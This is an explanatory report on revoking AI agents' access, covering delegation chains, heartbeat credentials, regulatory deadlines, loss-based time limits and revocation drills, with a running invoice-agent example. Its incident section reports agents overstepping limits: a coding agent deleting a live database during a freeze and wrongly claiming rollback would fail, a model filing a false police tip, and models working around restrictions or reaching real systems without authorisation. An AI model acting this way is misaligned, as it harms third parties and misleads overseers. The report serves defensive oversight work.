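Stopping everything the invoice agent ever interacted with would be simpler, but it could interrupt legitimate work. Suppose the sub-agent also checks bank details for the purchasing team, with the purchasing director's approval. Shutting it down would halt those checks, but leaving it running might let it use that approval to finish the invoice agent's work.

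Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording which approvals, or combinations of approvals, are sufficient for each piece of work. If either director's approval is enough for a check, it can continue after the finance director withdraws, but only once a new authorisation decision has transferred it to the purchasing director's approval. The transfer must happen in a single step and must not change the operation or widen its effects. If the check needs both approvals, it ends when either director withdraws. The queued payments end when the finance director withdraws, since the purchasing director has no authority over them.

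### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang built a working version and tested it on 17 cases. In the central comparison, a worker program scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. They then cancelled the work, waited for the acknowledgement, and checked whether the action still went through.

| What the test did | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Accepted in both |
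| Cancelled it and withdrew the approval, with no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled it, withdrew the approval and installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Withdrew the approval and installed a fence, then restarted the system or used a process with out-of-date information | 2 | Refused in both |

Of the other ten cases, two had missing evidence and came out as indeterminate, and two had known unfinished work and came out as not quiescent. One transferred work to an independent approval, and one accounted for actions accepted before the fence. The last four tested the system's safeguards, for example by trying to reopen a completed message or act with only one of two required approvals. All 17 cases had the expected outcome. A separately written checker gave the same result for every case and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified.

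The comparison is good evidence that the fence blocked the late action, since cancelling the work and withdrawing the approval had not been enough. But the actions were harmless entries in a local file, with no bank, cloud service or remote agent involved, and most situations had only one or two cases. The test therefore shows that the software follows its design, but not whether real suppliers could or would provide the fences and receipts it needs.

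The guarantee also depends on a complete list of routes. If the company's register omits the API key to the supplier database, and that database has no fence, the coordinator could mark the approval quiescent while the key still works.

### Which sub-agents should lose access

Before checking that work has stopped, the company has to decide whose work should stop. This question predates AI agents, and Hagström and colleagues classified the possible answers along three dimensions in 2001. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014) summarises these dimensions.

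- **Propagation** is how far the revocation spreads. It can affect only the invoice agent, or also everyone to whom the agent passed access.
- **Dominance** concerns someone who has the same permission from several sources. If those other sources depend on the person revoking, that person can remove their grants as well.
- **Resilience** separates deleting a permission from adding a denial that makes it inactive.

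The right choice depends on why access is being revoked. *Revocation postulates*, a later work on the same classification, contrasts an employee who changes jobs with one who has abused their rights. Permissions that the employee granted to others can reasonably stay after a job change, but should be revoked after abuse. By the same reasoning, a sub-agent might keep its access when the company replaces the invoice agent with a newer product, but should lose it if an attacker had been controlling the invoice agent.

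Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a precise rule for agents that receive access from several others. Each delegation is a link in a chain that starts with someone entitled to approve access. When the company withdraws one link, an agent loses access only if every chain leading to it used that link:

**agents that lose access = agents with a valid chain before − agents with a valid chain after**

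If the invoice agent and a purchasing agent both delegate to the same sub-agent, withdrawing the invoice agent's delegation leaves the sub-agent with valid authority from the purchasing agent. A system that automatically revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop the sub-agent unnecessarily. If the sub-agent has delegated to an agent at another company and revocation reaches only the first company's systems, the outside agent can keep acting when it should have been stopped.

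Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, running each one 20 times. In 320 withdrawals where an agent had another valid chain, VERA kept the agent running every time, while revoking everything below the withdrawn link stopped it every time. In all 880 cases where a revocation should have taken effect in another organisation's systems too, revoking within only one organisation's systems missed agents. These results follow almost directly from the definitions, and many of the cases are repeats, so they mainly confirm that the software applies its rule correctly. Shared agents seem common, though. Of 47 workflow graphs extracted from other developers' LangGraph applications, 31 had at least one component with several parents.

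When a company withdraws several delegations at once, as it might in an emergency, software that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately can leave an agent running with no valid approval. Suppose the company withdraws both of the sub-agent's delegations. Each withdrawal on its own leaves the other chain intact, so the sub-agent doesn't appear in either list of agents to stop, and combining the lists doesn't add it. In tests on random networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of multiple withdrawals. The software has to remove all the withdrawn links first and then work out which agents still have a chain.

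VERA treats any one chain as enough, so it would give the wrong result where an agent needs two approvals. It also does not deliver the revocation to the services that must enforce it, or handle payments that an agent submitted before losing access.

### Access that lapses without renewal

All of these designs need a revocation to reach the right places. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) instead proposes ending access when nothing renews it. In the paper's example of the problem, a coding assistant has sent out 50 sub-agents, each with a one-hour token. When the operator shuts down the assistant, the sub-agents keep changing and deploying code until their tokens expire.

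In Deochake's design, the parent agent regularly produces a signed, dated message called a heartbeat. A sub-agent has to include a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity. The receiving service checks the signature and date using the parent's public key, which it already holds, and its own clock. When the parent stops, its sub-agents soon have no recent heartbeat to present, even if the network is down and no service has heard about the shutdown:

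**longest delay = maximum heartbeat age + interval between heartbeats + clock error**

Deochake calculates that, with a heartbeat every ten seconds, an agent could keep acting for at most 40 seconds after its access is revoked. A one-hour token lasts 90 times as long, and the five-minute tokens that some companies could already use last about 7.5 times as long. In a test with 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy, all the agents lost access within the calculated limit.

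The method works only if the heartbeats stop. Suspending the invoice agent's account alone would achieve nothing if the agent's program kept running and signing them. A thief with the parent's signing key could also produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the company would then have to notify every service after all. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) notes that the time limit holds only under certain assumptions about keys and timing. As with live checks, a network fault can stop honest sub-agents too. The bank would still send the 14:00 batch, because it doesn't require a heartbeat.

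Another approach is to leave less access to revoke. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes PORTICO, a program that checks a coding agent's tool calls and can grant it access for one part of a task. For example, an agent changing a timeout setting starts with access to one source file and its test. When it needs a second file, PORTICO issues a temporary handle for it. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's list of tools and rejects any attempt to reuse it.

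The main test compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never revoked it. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent tried to reuse the temporary access afterwards, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten.

On other tasks, agents completed less work with PORTICO. They completed 31 of 42 runs on real code repositories, compared with all 42 without revocation. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to access that ended too early, rules that gave no way to get it back, and models that did not request it again. The invoice agent's work is more predictable, so the company could probably define the end of each task more accurately. PORTICO covers only calls that pass through it. A call it has already permitted can still take effect after access ends, unless the system checks again immediately before the call takes effect.

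### What revocation cannot undo

At 10:43, the company can still cancel the payments in the 14:00 batch before the bank sends them. The invoice agent can no longer do this because it lost that permission when its access was revoked. A member of staff therefore needs the same permission and a list of everything the agent had submitted, which is another reason to keep the agent's records after suspending its account.

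After 14:00, the company has to ask the suppliers or the bank to return the duplicate payments. Some suppliers may repay at once and others may offer a credit against the next invoice, but a fraudster will do neither. Zhu and Wang treat such repairs as separate work that needs its own authorisation. That makes sense here, because an agent that has just paid 12 invoices twice should not be in charge of recovering the money.

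Data that an agent has already disclosed is hard to recover. If the agent emailed a supplier's bank details to the wrong person, revoking its access to the mailbox does not remove the message from the recipient's inbox. The company can ask the recipient to delete it, but usually has no way to confirm that they did. The company may also have to tell the supplier or a regulator about the disclosure.

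Information can also stay inside AI systems. Revocation under PORTICO leaves the model's context unchanged, so an agent that loses access to a file can still have the file's contents in the conversation. The invoice agent might have written suppliers' details into a long-term memory that its replacement will read, or included them in a summary for the sub-agent. The company has to find and delete each copy separately, and restrict what other agents can do with any copies it keeps for the investigation.

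If a vendor has used the invoices to train a model, deleting the originals does not change the trained model. Reliably removing their influence could mean retraining it without them, which a customer can rarely demand. The company can control this risk much better beforehand, by barring the vendor from training on its data and keeping bank details away from agents that don't need them.

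## How fast should revocation be?

No law or widely used standard sets one revocation time for all AI systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, but they set no time limit. A company can borrow a deadline from another field, or calculate one from the harm its agent could do before it stops.

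### Deadlines in other fields

The payment card industry has the strictest wording. Under Requirement 8.2.5 of PCI DSS, organisations must revoke a departed user's access "immediately", which the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) defines as without delay, in real time or near real time. According to WithPCI's *8.2.5 Access for terminated users is immediately revoked*, the assessor compares records of departed users with current access lists to check that their accounts no longer work. A company that took a week to disable an account could still pass if it finished before the assessor looked.

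PCI DSS sets a longer deadline, 90 days, for removing or disabling accounts that nobody uses (WithPCI, *8.2.6 Inactive user accounts are removed or disabled within 90 days*). A forgotten agent's account may never count as inactive, because a scheduled task can keep signing in every night.

*CIP-004-7*, a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires an electricity grid company to remove a person's ability to connect remotely or enter protected areas unescorted within 24 hours of a "termination action". After a transfer, the company must withdraw access by the end of the calendar day after it decides the person no longer needs it, which allows between 24 and 48 hours depending on the time of the decision. For high-impact systems, the company has 30 days to revoke a departed person's remaining individual accounts and change any shared passwords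 the person knew.

It makes sense to cut off routes into the network first and remove individual accounts afterwards, because an engineer who can no longer reach the network has little use for an old account on one machine. But the invoice agent's API key may work for anyone who can reach the supplier database, so thirty days would be far too long to leave it active when a departing developer may have copied it.

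NERC's approach to evidence is worth copying outside the electricity industry. For the 24-hour rule, its examples include a dated sign-off form along with logs or something else showing that the person no longer has access. Auditors should cite the version number, because NERC asks to retire CIP-004-7 in its *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval*.

The CA/Browser Forum, whose members include certificate issuers and browser makers, sets rules for the certificates that websites use. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* gives an issuer 24 hours to revoke a certificate if its holder asks, or if there is evidence that someone else has the private key. For other problems, including evidence of misuse, the issuer should revoke the certificate within 24 hours but has up to five days. The rules exempt short-lived certificates from these deadlines.

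This period runs from when the issuer receives a report to when it publishes the revocation, so it includes its investigation. After publication, a service may still accept the certificate because it relies on a stored status response, which the rules allow to remain valid for up to ten days.

NIST lets each organisation set its own time limits for revoking access. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security* reproduces PS-4, which leaves the time limit blank and starts it when employment ends. Two controls in FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* are more useful for agents. AC-2(3) covers accounts that break the organisation's policy, as well as expired, inactive and ownerless accounts. AC-2(13) covers people who pose a significant risk, and its time limit starts when the organisation discovers that risk.

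FedRAMP used to set some of these values for cloud providers. Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level* gives the former limit for AC-2(13) as one hour, and Cloudaware's *PS-4 Personnel Termination (L)(M)(H)* gives four hours for PS-4. FedRAMP announced in *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) that it was removing most of its fixed values. It argued that a "minimum bar" also becomes a ceiling, because hardly any provider tries to exceed it. Existing providers will generally start setting and documenting their own values at their first independent assessment completed after 1 January 2027.

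Other governments still set a time limit. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Personnel Security Standard* requires state agencies to disable access immediately after notice of a termination, and within two hours at most.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | What the organisation must have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 8.2.5 | A user's departure | "Immediately" | Made the account unusable |
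| NERC CIP-004-7, departures | The termination action | 24 hours | Removed remote and unescorted physical access |
| NERC CIP-004-7, transfers | The company's decision that the person no longer needs the access | End of the next calendar day | Revoked the unneeded access |
| CA/Browser Forum, stolen private key | A report or other notice | 24 hours | Published the revocation |
| CA/Browser Forum, misused certificate | A report or other notice | 5 days, preferably 24 hours | Published the revocation |
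| NIST PS-4 | The end of employment | The organisation chooses | Disabled system access |
| NIST AC-2(13) | Discovery of a significant risk | The organisation chooses | Disabled the account |
| Maryland's version of PS-4 | Notice of the termination | 2 hours | Disabled system access |

Companies should distinguish these limits from reporting deadlines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) says that cloud providers now have as little as 15 minutes to report some security incidents. A provider could meet that deadline while a stolen credential still worked.

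### Why staff deadlines suit agents badly

An employer usually knows about a departure in advance, but it gets no warning that an invoice agent will start paying bills twice. For dismissals, NIST's discussion of PS-4, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, mentions that organisations sometimes consider disabling an account before telling the person. Access can then end before the person has any reason to misuse it.

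Most former employees never try to use their old accounts, so a few hours' delay usually does no harm. But an agent that a company stops for misbehaving is already doing damage, perhaps by making two payments a minute. The CA/Browser Forum's five-day limit for revoking a misused certificate may suit a website, but it would be too slow for an agent.

The starting point of a revocation deadline matters as much as its length. Under NERC's transfer rule, a manager who suspects on Monday that someone no longer needs access, but doesn't decide so until Thursday, has until the end of Friday to revoke it. A company that measured only revocation time for its agents would similarly miss the delay before the decision. It should also record exposure time, which starts with the event that should have ended the access.

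AC-2(13) is the closest fit for an agent, because its deadline runs from the discovery of a risk rather than from a resignation. It refers to individuals, so the company would have to extend it to AI identities in its own policy. Staff deadlines are still reasonable for some planned events, such as a change of owner. When the company replaces the invoice agent with another product, it can schedule the old agent's access to end at the switch.

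### Calculating a limit from the loss

Suppose the invoice agent can release 120 payments an hour, averaging €400 each. It handles only about 200 invoices a week, so it is idle most of the time, but a fault that makes it pay the same invoices repeatedly could keep it running at full speed.

**loss rate = 120 × €400 = €48,000 an hour, or €800 a minute**

The finance director decides that the company could tolerate losing €8,000 in one incident. Dividing the tolerable loss by the loss rate gives the longest exposure the company can accept:

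**exposure limit = €8,000 / €800 per minute = 10 minutes**

If staff need seven minutes to notice the problem and decide to act, the rest is available for revocation:

**revocation limit = 10 − 7 = 3 minutes**

In the earlier timeline, a payment service that checked each token with the issuer and cached the result for one minute stopped accepting the agent's requests three minutes after the manager's decision. That just meets the limit, with no margin for a slow phone call. A service that checked only the token's expiry took 61 minutes, so the total exposure was 68 minutes and the possible loss was €54,400.

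Under the borrowed deadlines, the agent working at full speed could release €48,000 within FedRAMP's former one-hour limit, €96,000 within Maryland's two hours and about €1.15 million within NERC's 24 hours.

The ten-minute figure depends on the assumption that every payment is wrong and of average size. In the batch the agent submitted at 09:50, 12 of the 30 payments (40%) were duplicates. A thief, however, would probably make every payment for the full €2,000.

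| Situation | Loss per minute | Exposure limit | Left for revocation after 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of payments are wrong, at the average size | €320 | 25 minutes | 18 minutes |
| All are wrong, at the average size | €800 | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| All are wrong, at the €2,000 limit | €4,000 | 2 minutes | None |

Staff may not know whether an alarm was caused by a fault or a thief, so the last row deserves serious attention. Improving revocation would not help in that case, because the company would exceed its tolerance five minutes before anyone decided to act. The company could instead reduce the loss rate by having the payment service limit payments to €8,000 in any 60 minutes. The agent could still pay a normal week's invoices (€80,000) in ten hours. After the seven minutes of detection and decision, the company would have 53 minutes to revoke access, whatever the size of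 the payments.

A delay before payments become final has a similar effect. Staff can cancel the agent's payments until the bank sends them at 14:00. They have more than four hours to notice a wrong payment submitted at 09:50, but only five minutes if it is submitted at 13:55. Holding every payment for at least two hours would give more dependable protection than a fixed cut-off.

The seven-minute figure also needs checking, because it might be right on a weekday, when the accounts payable manager is at a desk, but unrealistic on a Sunday night. If nobody can stop the agent until Monday morning, the company should either block payments over the weekend or let an automatic control suspend the agent.

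The same calculation works for data. Suppose the company could tolerate a thief copying 50 suppliers' bank details, and the database answers 1,000 lookups a minute. The exposure limit is then three seconds. The agent needs far fewer lookups, so the database could restrict it to ten a minute, which would raise the exposure limit to five minutes.

The person who sets the tolerance should have authority to accept the loss, and should record their reasons before an incident. An auditor should be suspicious if the tolerance exactly matches what the existing systems achieve, because somebody may have started with a revocation time of 61 minutes and chosen the tolerance to fit it.

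### When a single action does too much harm

Division by a loss rate makes sense only when harm builds up gradually. The company should also compare its tolerance with the worst single action the agent could take:

**if the largest single loss > the tolerable loss, no revocation time is short enough**

The invoice agent passes this test for payments because one payment can cost at most €2,000 and the tolerance is €8,000. If the company raised the payment limit to €10,000, the first wrong payment could exceed the tolerance before any alarm went off. Deleting the supplier database or sending every supplier's bank details to a stranger could also fail the test.

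Small actions can be irreversible too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that tried to get its user into gym classes. It made unapproved changes to the booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. Revoking its access a second later would not have restored that customer's place.

For actions like these, protection has to be in place before the action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by multiple agents for moderate-stakes actions, and human approval as well for high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they use the same model and read the same forged invoice. A fixed limit at the enforcement point is more dependable because it applies whatever the agents conclude.

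A company can also block suspicious actions automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that checks for attempts by models to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can miss things, so the most dangerous actions should still require approval.

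Sometimes the company can make the action reversible. The supplier database could mark records as deleted and keep them for 30 days, and the company could keep backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach. A deletion would then take some hours to repair, and the company could go back to calculating a time limit.

### Detection, decision and revocation in real incidents

Public incidents suggest that detection often takes much longer than revocation. Drift is an AI chat product for sales teams, and its customers connect it to their Salesforce records through OAuth tokens. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to export data from hundreds of companies. Google's threat intelligence team found that the exports ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Salesloft, which owns Drift, worked with Salesforce to revoke the tokens on 20 August.

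Exposure therefore lasted at least 12 days, counting from the first known misuse rather than the theft. Detection and decision together probably took up nearly all of that time, though the dates do not show how long each took. Reducing the revocation step from 61 minutes to three would have shortened a 12-day exposure by about 0.3%. The attackers also searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys. Revoking the Drift tokens did not disable those credentials, so customers had to find and replace them separately.

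An agent's deletion of production data in July 2025 shows the opposite pattern. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. During a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin discovered the loss after the command had finished, so neither a quicker decision nor quicker revocation could have prevented it. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but the rollback succeeded. Replit's response included separating development databases from live ones, which limits access rather than speeding up revocation.

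The false police tip that went undetected for 72 days came from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model submitted the tip at 23:27 on 18 July 2026. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description near the scene.

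According to the police department's account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, ended the automated test and added a validation step for future tests. The account does not give separate times for the decision to end the test and the shutdown itself. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery.

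| Incident | Start of exposure | Detection | Decision | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift token theft | By 8 August 2025 | On or before 20 August | On or before 20 August | 20 August |
| Deletion of Replit user's data | The deletion command | After the command finished | Too late to prevent the loss | Too late to prevent the loss |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026, 23:27 | 28 September | No separate time given | No separate time given |

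Even an instant shutdown on 28 September could not have withdrawn the tip. The tip did not harm the investigation because the police website's system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. A limit set beforehand might have prevented it. According to The Pulse of NH, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms.

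Exposure time excludes the nine days before notification, but that delay matters to the people affected, who may have records to correct or systems to check. The police called the overall delay "unacceptable", while Anthropic said that the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact. The company's incident record should list the time of notification separately, so that readers can see a late warning even when the shutdown was quick.

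Besides the tip, Anthropic's October report included a case in which a model submitted forms to an undisclosed government website instead of stopping before submission (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Most of the reported behaviour involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. An agent that behaves this way may look for another route when a service starts refusing its requests, so the company should withdraw all the agent's credentials together where possible.

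Anthropic had already found three more serious incidents by reviewing old transcripts, in which models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

These public cases probably exaggerate typical detection times, because an incident that staff notice and stop within a minute rarely makes the news. But Delinea's survey also suggests that detection is often slow, since few respondents detected out-of-scope access as it happened. A company working to reduce its revocation time should also check whether anyone would notice that access needed to be revoked.

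### Suggested limits by harm and reversibility

The limits in this table are judgements, not requirements from any standard. The second row uses the invoice agent's results, and another company's figures could be quite different.

| Kind of access | Example | Longest exposure | Longest revocation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action could exceed the tolerable loss | Delete the supplier database | None | No time is short enough; require approval or make the action reversible |
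| Harm builds up quickly and is hard to undo | Release payments; read suppliers' bank details | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Actions affect outsiders, but the company can undo them | Put a supplier's invoice on hold | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Actions are internal and easy to undo | Add a note to an invoice | 2 days | 1 day |

If an agent's permissions fall into several rows, the strictest limit should apply to the whole identity unless the company can withdraw the permissions separately. The invoice agent's API key gives access to suppliers' bank details, so it has a three-minute limit. A key that took 23 minutes to stop working, as in the slowest of Leon's tests, would exceed that limit. The company would have to replace the key with a credential it can revoke faster, or reduce what the key can access.

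The slowest service has to meet the limit too, so the company should not report an average across services.

For the second row, there is no time to call a meeting, so the company should authorise staff on duty to suspend the agent without asking the finance director. It should also tell them in advance that nobody will blame them for a reasonable false alarm. Otherwise, the decision could take longer than all the other steps combined.

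### The cost of revoking too readily

Fast revocation can cut off an agent's access because of a false alarm, and if a company ignores this problem, staff may avoid using the control. Suppose a monitoring program wrongly flags 0.5% of the invoice agent's 10,000 payments a year, producing 50 false alarms. If the agent has two real faults a year and the program catches both, 50 of the 52 alarms (96%) are false.

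The company can let each alarm suspend the agent automatically, or have a person look first. If waiting for a person adds five minutes to each real fault, it costs €4,000 a time at €800 a minute, or €8,000 a year. Automatic suspension is therefore worthwhile if each false alarm costs less than:

**€8,000 / 50 = €160**

Paying some suppliers an hour late probably costs less than that. The answer could be different for an agent that schedules hospital staff or controls machinery, where one mistaken shutdown might do more harm than several minutes of misbehaviour. With so many false alarms, staff may also start restoring access without investigating, and automatic suspension would then protect very little.

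A false alarm is less disruptive if the company withdraws only some of the agent's permissions. For example, it could suspend the permission to release payments but let the agent continue reading invoices and preparing payments for later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents keep partial functionality when some functions fail. If an investigator finds signs that an attacker controls the agent, the company can withdraw the remaining permissions.

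Revocation can harm people when the deadline is shorter than the time they need to prepare. Until 2018, issuers of website certificates had 24 hours to revoke a certificate for any of 15 reasons. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) introduced a five-day limit because, when there was no immediate threat of misuse, revocation could cause "undue harm" to holders who could not replace their certificates in time.

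The problem continued after the change. In Mozilla's *DigiCert*, a public discussion of one late revocation, a comment describes how Google's Chrome team learned that several major DigiCert customers were struggling to replace their certificates within 24 hours. Another participant complained that issuers often gave the same list of reasons for delay. Participants also disagreed about when the time limit had started. A deadline with frequent exceptions provides little protection, but enforcing this one could have interrupted services that people relied on.

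Sometimes a deadline forces revocation when nobody is in danger. *Compliance Update* (2026), a notice from the certificate issuer SSL.com, attributes a mass revocation on 3 April 2026 to a component that had not followed the required validation method exactly. The checks had still succeeded, and there was no sign of compromise. For an AI agent, a missing signature on an approval form should not trigger the same three-minute shutdown as a stolen token.

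The best way to make revocation less disruptive is to prepare a replacement. If the company can issue the invoice agent a new key in two minutes, it has little reason to hesitate before deleting the old one. It also needs a manual fallback. Staff could probably pay the most urgent invoices by hand for a few days, but only if some of them still have access to the payment service and know how to use it.

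Anyone who can revoke access, or trick someone else into revoking it, can disrupt the business. A disgruntled administrator could disable every agent on the last day of the month. An outsider could send false reports of a stolen key until somebody suspended the invoice agent, then pose as a supplier and press staff to make an urgent payment by hand. The fallback procedure should therefore include the same check on bank details as the normal one.

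The CA/Browser Forum rules separate reporting from revocation. Anyone affected can report a problem, but the issuer investigates and should consider who is complaining and how revocation would affect others. A company can similarly let any employee report a problem with the invoice agent, but allow only the agent's owner and the staff on duty to suspend it.

One authorised person should be able to suspend one agent, because waiting for a second person could use up the whole three minutes. Restoring access or deleting an identity can wait for two people to approve it. Actions that affect many agents at once, such as withdrawing a shared signing key, should normally need two people as well. Control AC-3(2) in NIST's catalogue requires dual authorisation for whichever commands the organisation selects. Under these rules, an attacker who steals one administrator's credentials could interrupt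 the invoice agent's work, but could not turn a compromised agent back on.

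## How is revocation time tested and proved?

The company has set itself a three-minute limit for withdrawing the invoice agent's access, and an auditor will want evidence that it can meet that limit. The best evidence comes from revocation drills, in which the company deliberately withdraws access, times the withdrawal and checks whether any actions still succeed. Much of the difficulty is in knowing when to stop timing.

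### Why a closed ticket proves little

Companies often record a revocation as a ticket, which somebody closes after changing a setting. RSA's *A completed change request to remove Aveksa Application/Directory entitlements from a user* (2020) describes a case in which the company's identity management software showed a request to remove a user's access as completed, but the user still had the access. The removal had no effect because the user was also listed as an owner of the application, and owners got that access automatically. An auditor who checked only that the request was closed would have missed the problem.

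A ticket can also be accurate but incomplete. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Revocation of security access required within 24 hours of major employment change* says state departments must remove access from every application and keep records of each deactivation. It warns that disabling network access or single sign-on is not enough. A ticket marked "identity disabled" would likewise not cover the invoice agent's API key.

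Success messages from software have the same weakness, as Leon found with Google's deletion screen.

### Six stages of a revocation

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. In the paper's setup, an issuer sends notice of a revocation to receivers, which pass it on to the gateways in front of an agent's tools.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
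|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No other system has the information |
| C1 | The issuer has queued a signed notice | The notice may never leave the queue |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the notice | The receiver may lose it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the notice | The receiver may fail to pass it to a gateway |
| C4 | Every gateway has recorded the denial and sent a receipt | An action may have taken effect anyway |
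| C5 | No forbidden action took effect through any gateway during a set period | An action may come later, or through a gateway that nobody listed |

A revocation counts as complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every gateway on the list has enforced it, and no forbidden action took effect through those gateways in the period.

No amount of evidence from C0 to C3 can show whether every gateway enforced a revocation. For example, the receivers might store the same notice in two revocations. In the first, every gateway gets the notice and refuses the agent. In the second, a connection fails, one gateway never gets the notice, and a payment goes through. The records up to C3 are identical, so any program that reads only those records must return the same result for both.

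### What happened when one connection failed

Liu and colleagues created this failure on 16 rented cloud machines, eight of which were gateways. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent each revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. A test program then sent 225 calls to the gateways. Every call that got through created a harmless file or database row. In the fault condition, a firewall rule cut receiver B off from its four gateways but left all other connections working.

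Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation. Receiver A's gateways refused all 113 of their calls, while receiver B's gateways allowed all 112 of theirs, and all 112 took effect. With the firewall rule removed, receiver B's gateways got the notice and the system refused all 225 calls, as it had when there was no fault. The researchers counted effects by inspecting the files and the database, so the result does not depend on what the gateways reported.

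The researchers ran 30 rounds of this experiment, then another 30 on a second set of 16 machines. The fault let through exactly 112 calls in every round, or 49.8% of the calls. That percentage depends on which calls the researchers had assigned in advance to receiver B's gateways, so it does not estimate how often revocations fail. The experiment shows that half of an agent's access can remain after a revocation that looks successful to the issuer and to both receivers.

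Once a receiver has acknowledged a notice, Keycloak treats it as delivered, so it does not resend the notice or include it when a receiver later requests missed ones. A company therefore needs a way to respond when a gateway sends no receipt, because a second delivery route would not be enough.

The result did not depend on the gateway software. When Liu and colleagues used a different policy engine and a different tool for creating the fault, on one machine, 112 of the 225 calls again took effect. They also tested two actions generated by a live group of agents. Both were refused after a normal revocation, but one went through when the revocation notice did not reach its gateway.

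The larger live test ran an existing benchmark agent on ten tasks involving files or databases. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly small model. After the agent's first tool call, the test held back the result, revoked the agent's access and waited until both receivers had the notice. The agent then got its result and could retry, switch tools or stop.

| Condition | Runs | Runs with later calls | Later calls | Calls allowed | Effects |
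|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateways enforced the revocation | 20 | 17 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Receivers stored it, but enforcement failed | 20 | 18 | 344 | 344 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls when the gateways refused them, so the two rows do not compare equal numbers of attempts. Only 4 of the 60 runs in the whole test passed the benchmark's own checks, so the results are evidence of what a revoked agent can still change, not of how well it works. In three of the 20 runs with normal revocation, the agent made no further calls, so those runs did not test enforcement. Similarly, a company whose agent stops making calls after a revocation cannot conclude from this alone that the revocation was enforced.

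Liu and colleagues also compared ways of deciding that a revocation is complete, using eight scripted cases of which only one was complete. Under a rule that accepted storage by the receivers, all eight counted as complete, so seven answers were wrong. Waiting for a receipt from every gateway still produced five wrong answers. Their full check, through C5, made no mistakes, but it had been designed with these cases in mind, so its perfect score is not very informative. The five errors matter more, because many companies would be satisfied with receipts from every gateway.

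The main experiment used one cloud region, one version of Keycloak with an experimental notification feature, the researchers' own connector and one kind of fault. The live test used one model. A completed check covers only the listed gateways, the calls observed and the period chosen. In a simulation, adding repair routes greatly reduced the calls that wrongly got through, but it exceeded the preset message limit when half of the notices were suppressed. A method for concentrating effort on the riskiest access did not achieve the specified 30% improvement. The study does not estimate how common the failure is in real companies, and nobody seems to have measured it.

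### A drill protocol

For the invoice agent, the company could run a drill as follows.

1. Choose the identity and the trigger. The drill should use the invoice agent's real identity, because a test account may have different roles and reach different servers. The trigger could be a planted fault, such as two identical one-cent payments to the company's own account, so that the drill also measures how long staff take to notice.

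2. List every credential and enforcement point, and decide how long to observe them. Nobody should change the list after the drill starts. Otherwise it is tempting to drop a slow service on the grounds that it was never really in scope.

3. Synchronise the clocks. Liu and colleagues kept their machines within 10 milliseconds of each other. For a three-minute limit, a second is close enough, but if the payment service's clock were 20 seconds slow, a revocation that took 3 minutes 10 seconds would appear to take 2 minutes 50.

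4. Send harmless marked actions through every path, using a test program that holds copies of the agent's credentials. Each action carries its own number, so that anyone who finds it later in a bank statement or database can tell when the program sent it. All of them should succeed before the revocation. If one path refuses from the start, its refusals afterwards prove nothing.

5. Revoke access while the agent is doing real work, since that is when it renews tokens, starts sub-agents and fills queues. Staff should follow the normal procedure. The clock starts at the decision to withdraw access, not when somebody clicks the button.

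6. Keep sending after the first refusal. Leon's deleted keys worked on some servers and failed on others, so one refusal may be followed by an acceptance. With 60-minute tokens, the test should continue for a little over an hour.

7. Record the last accepted action at each service, then search the destination systems for later effects, such as payments accepted before the revocation.

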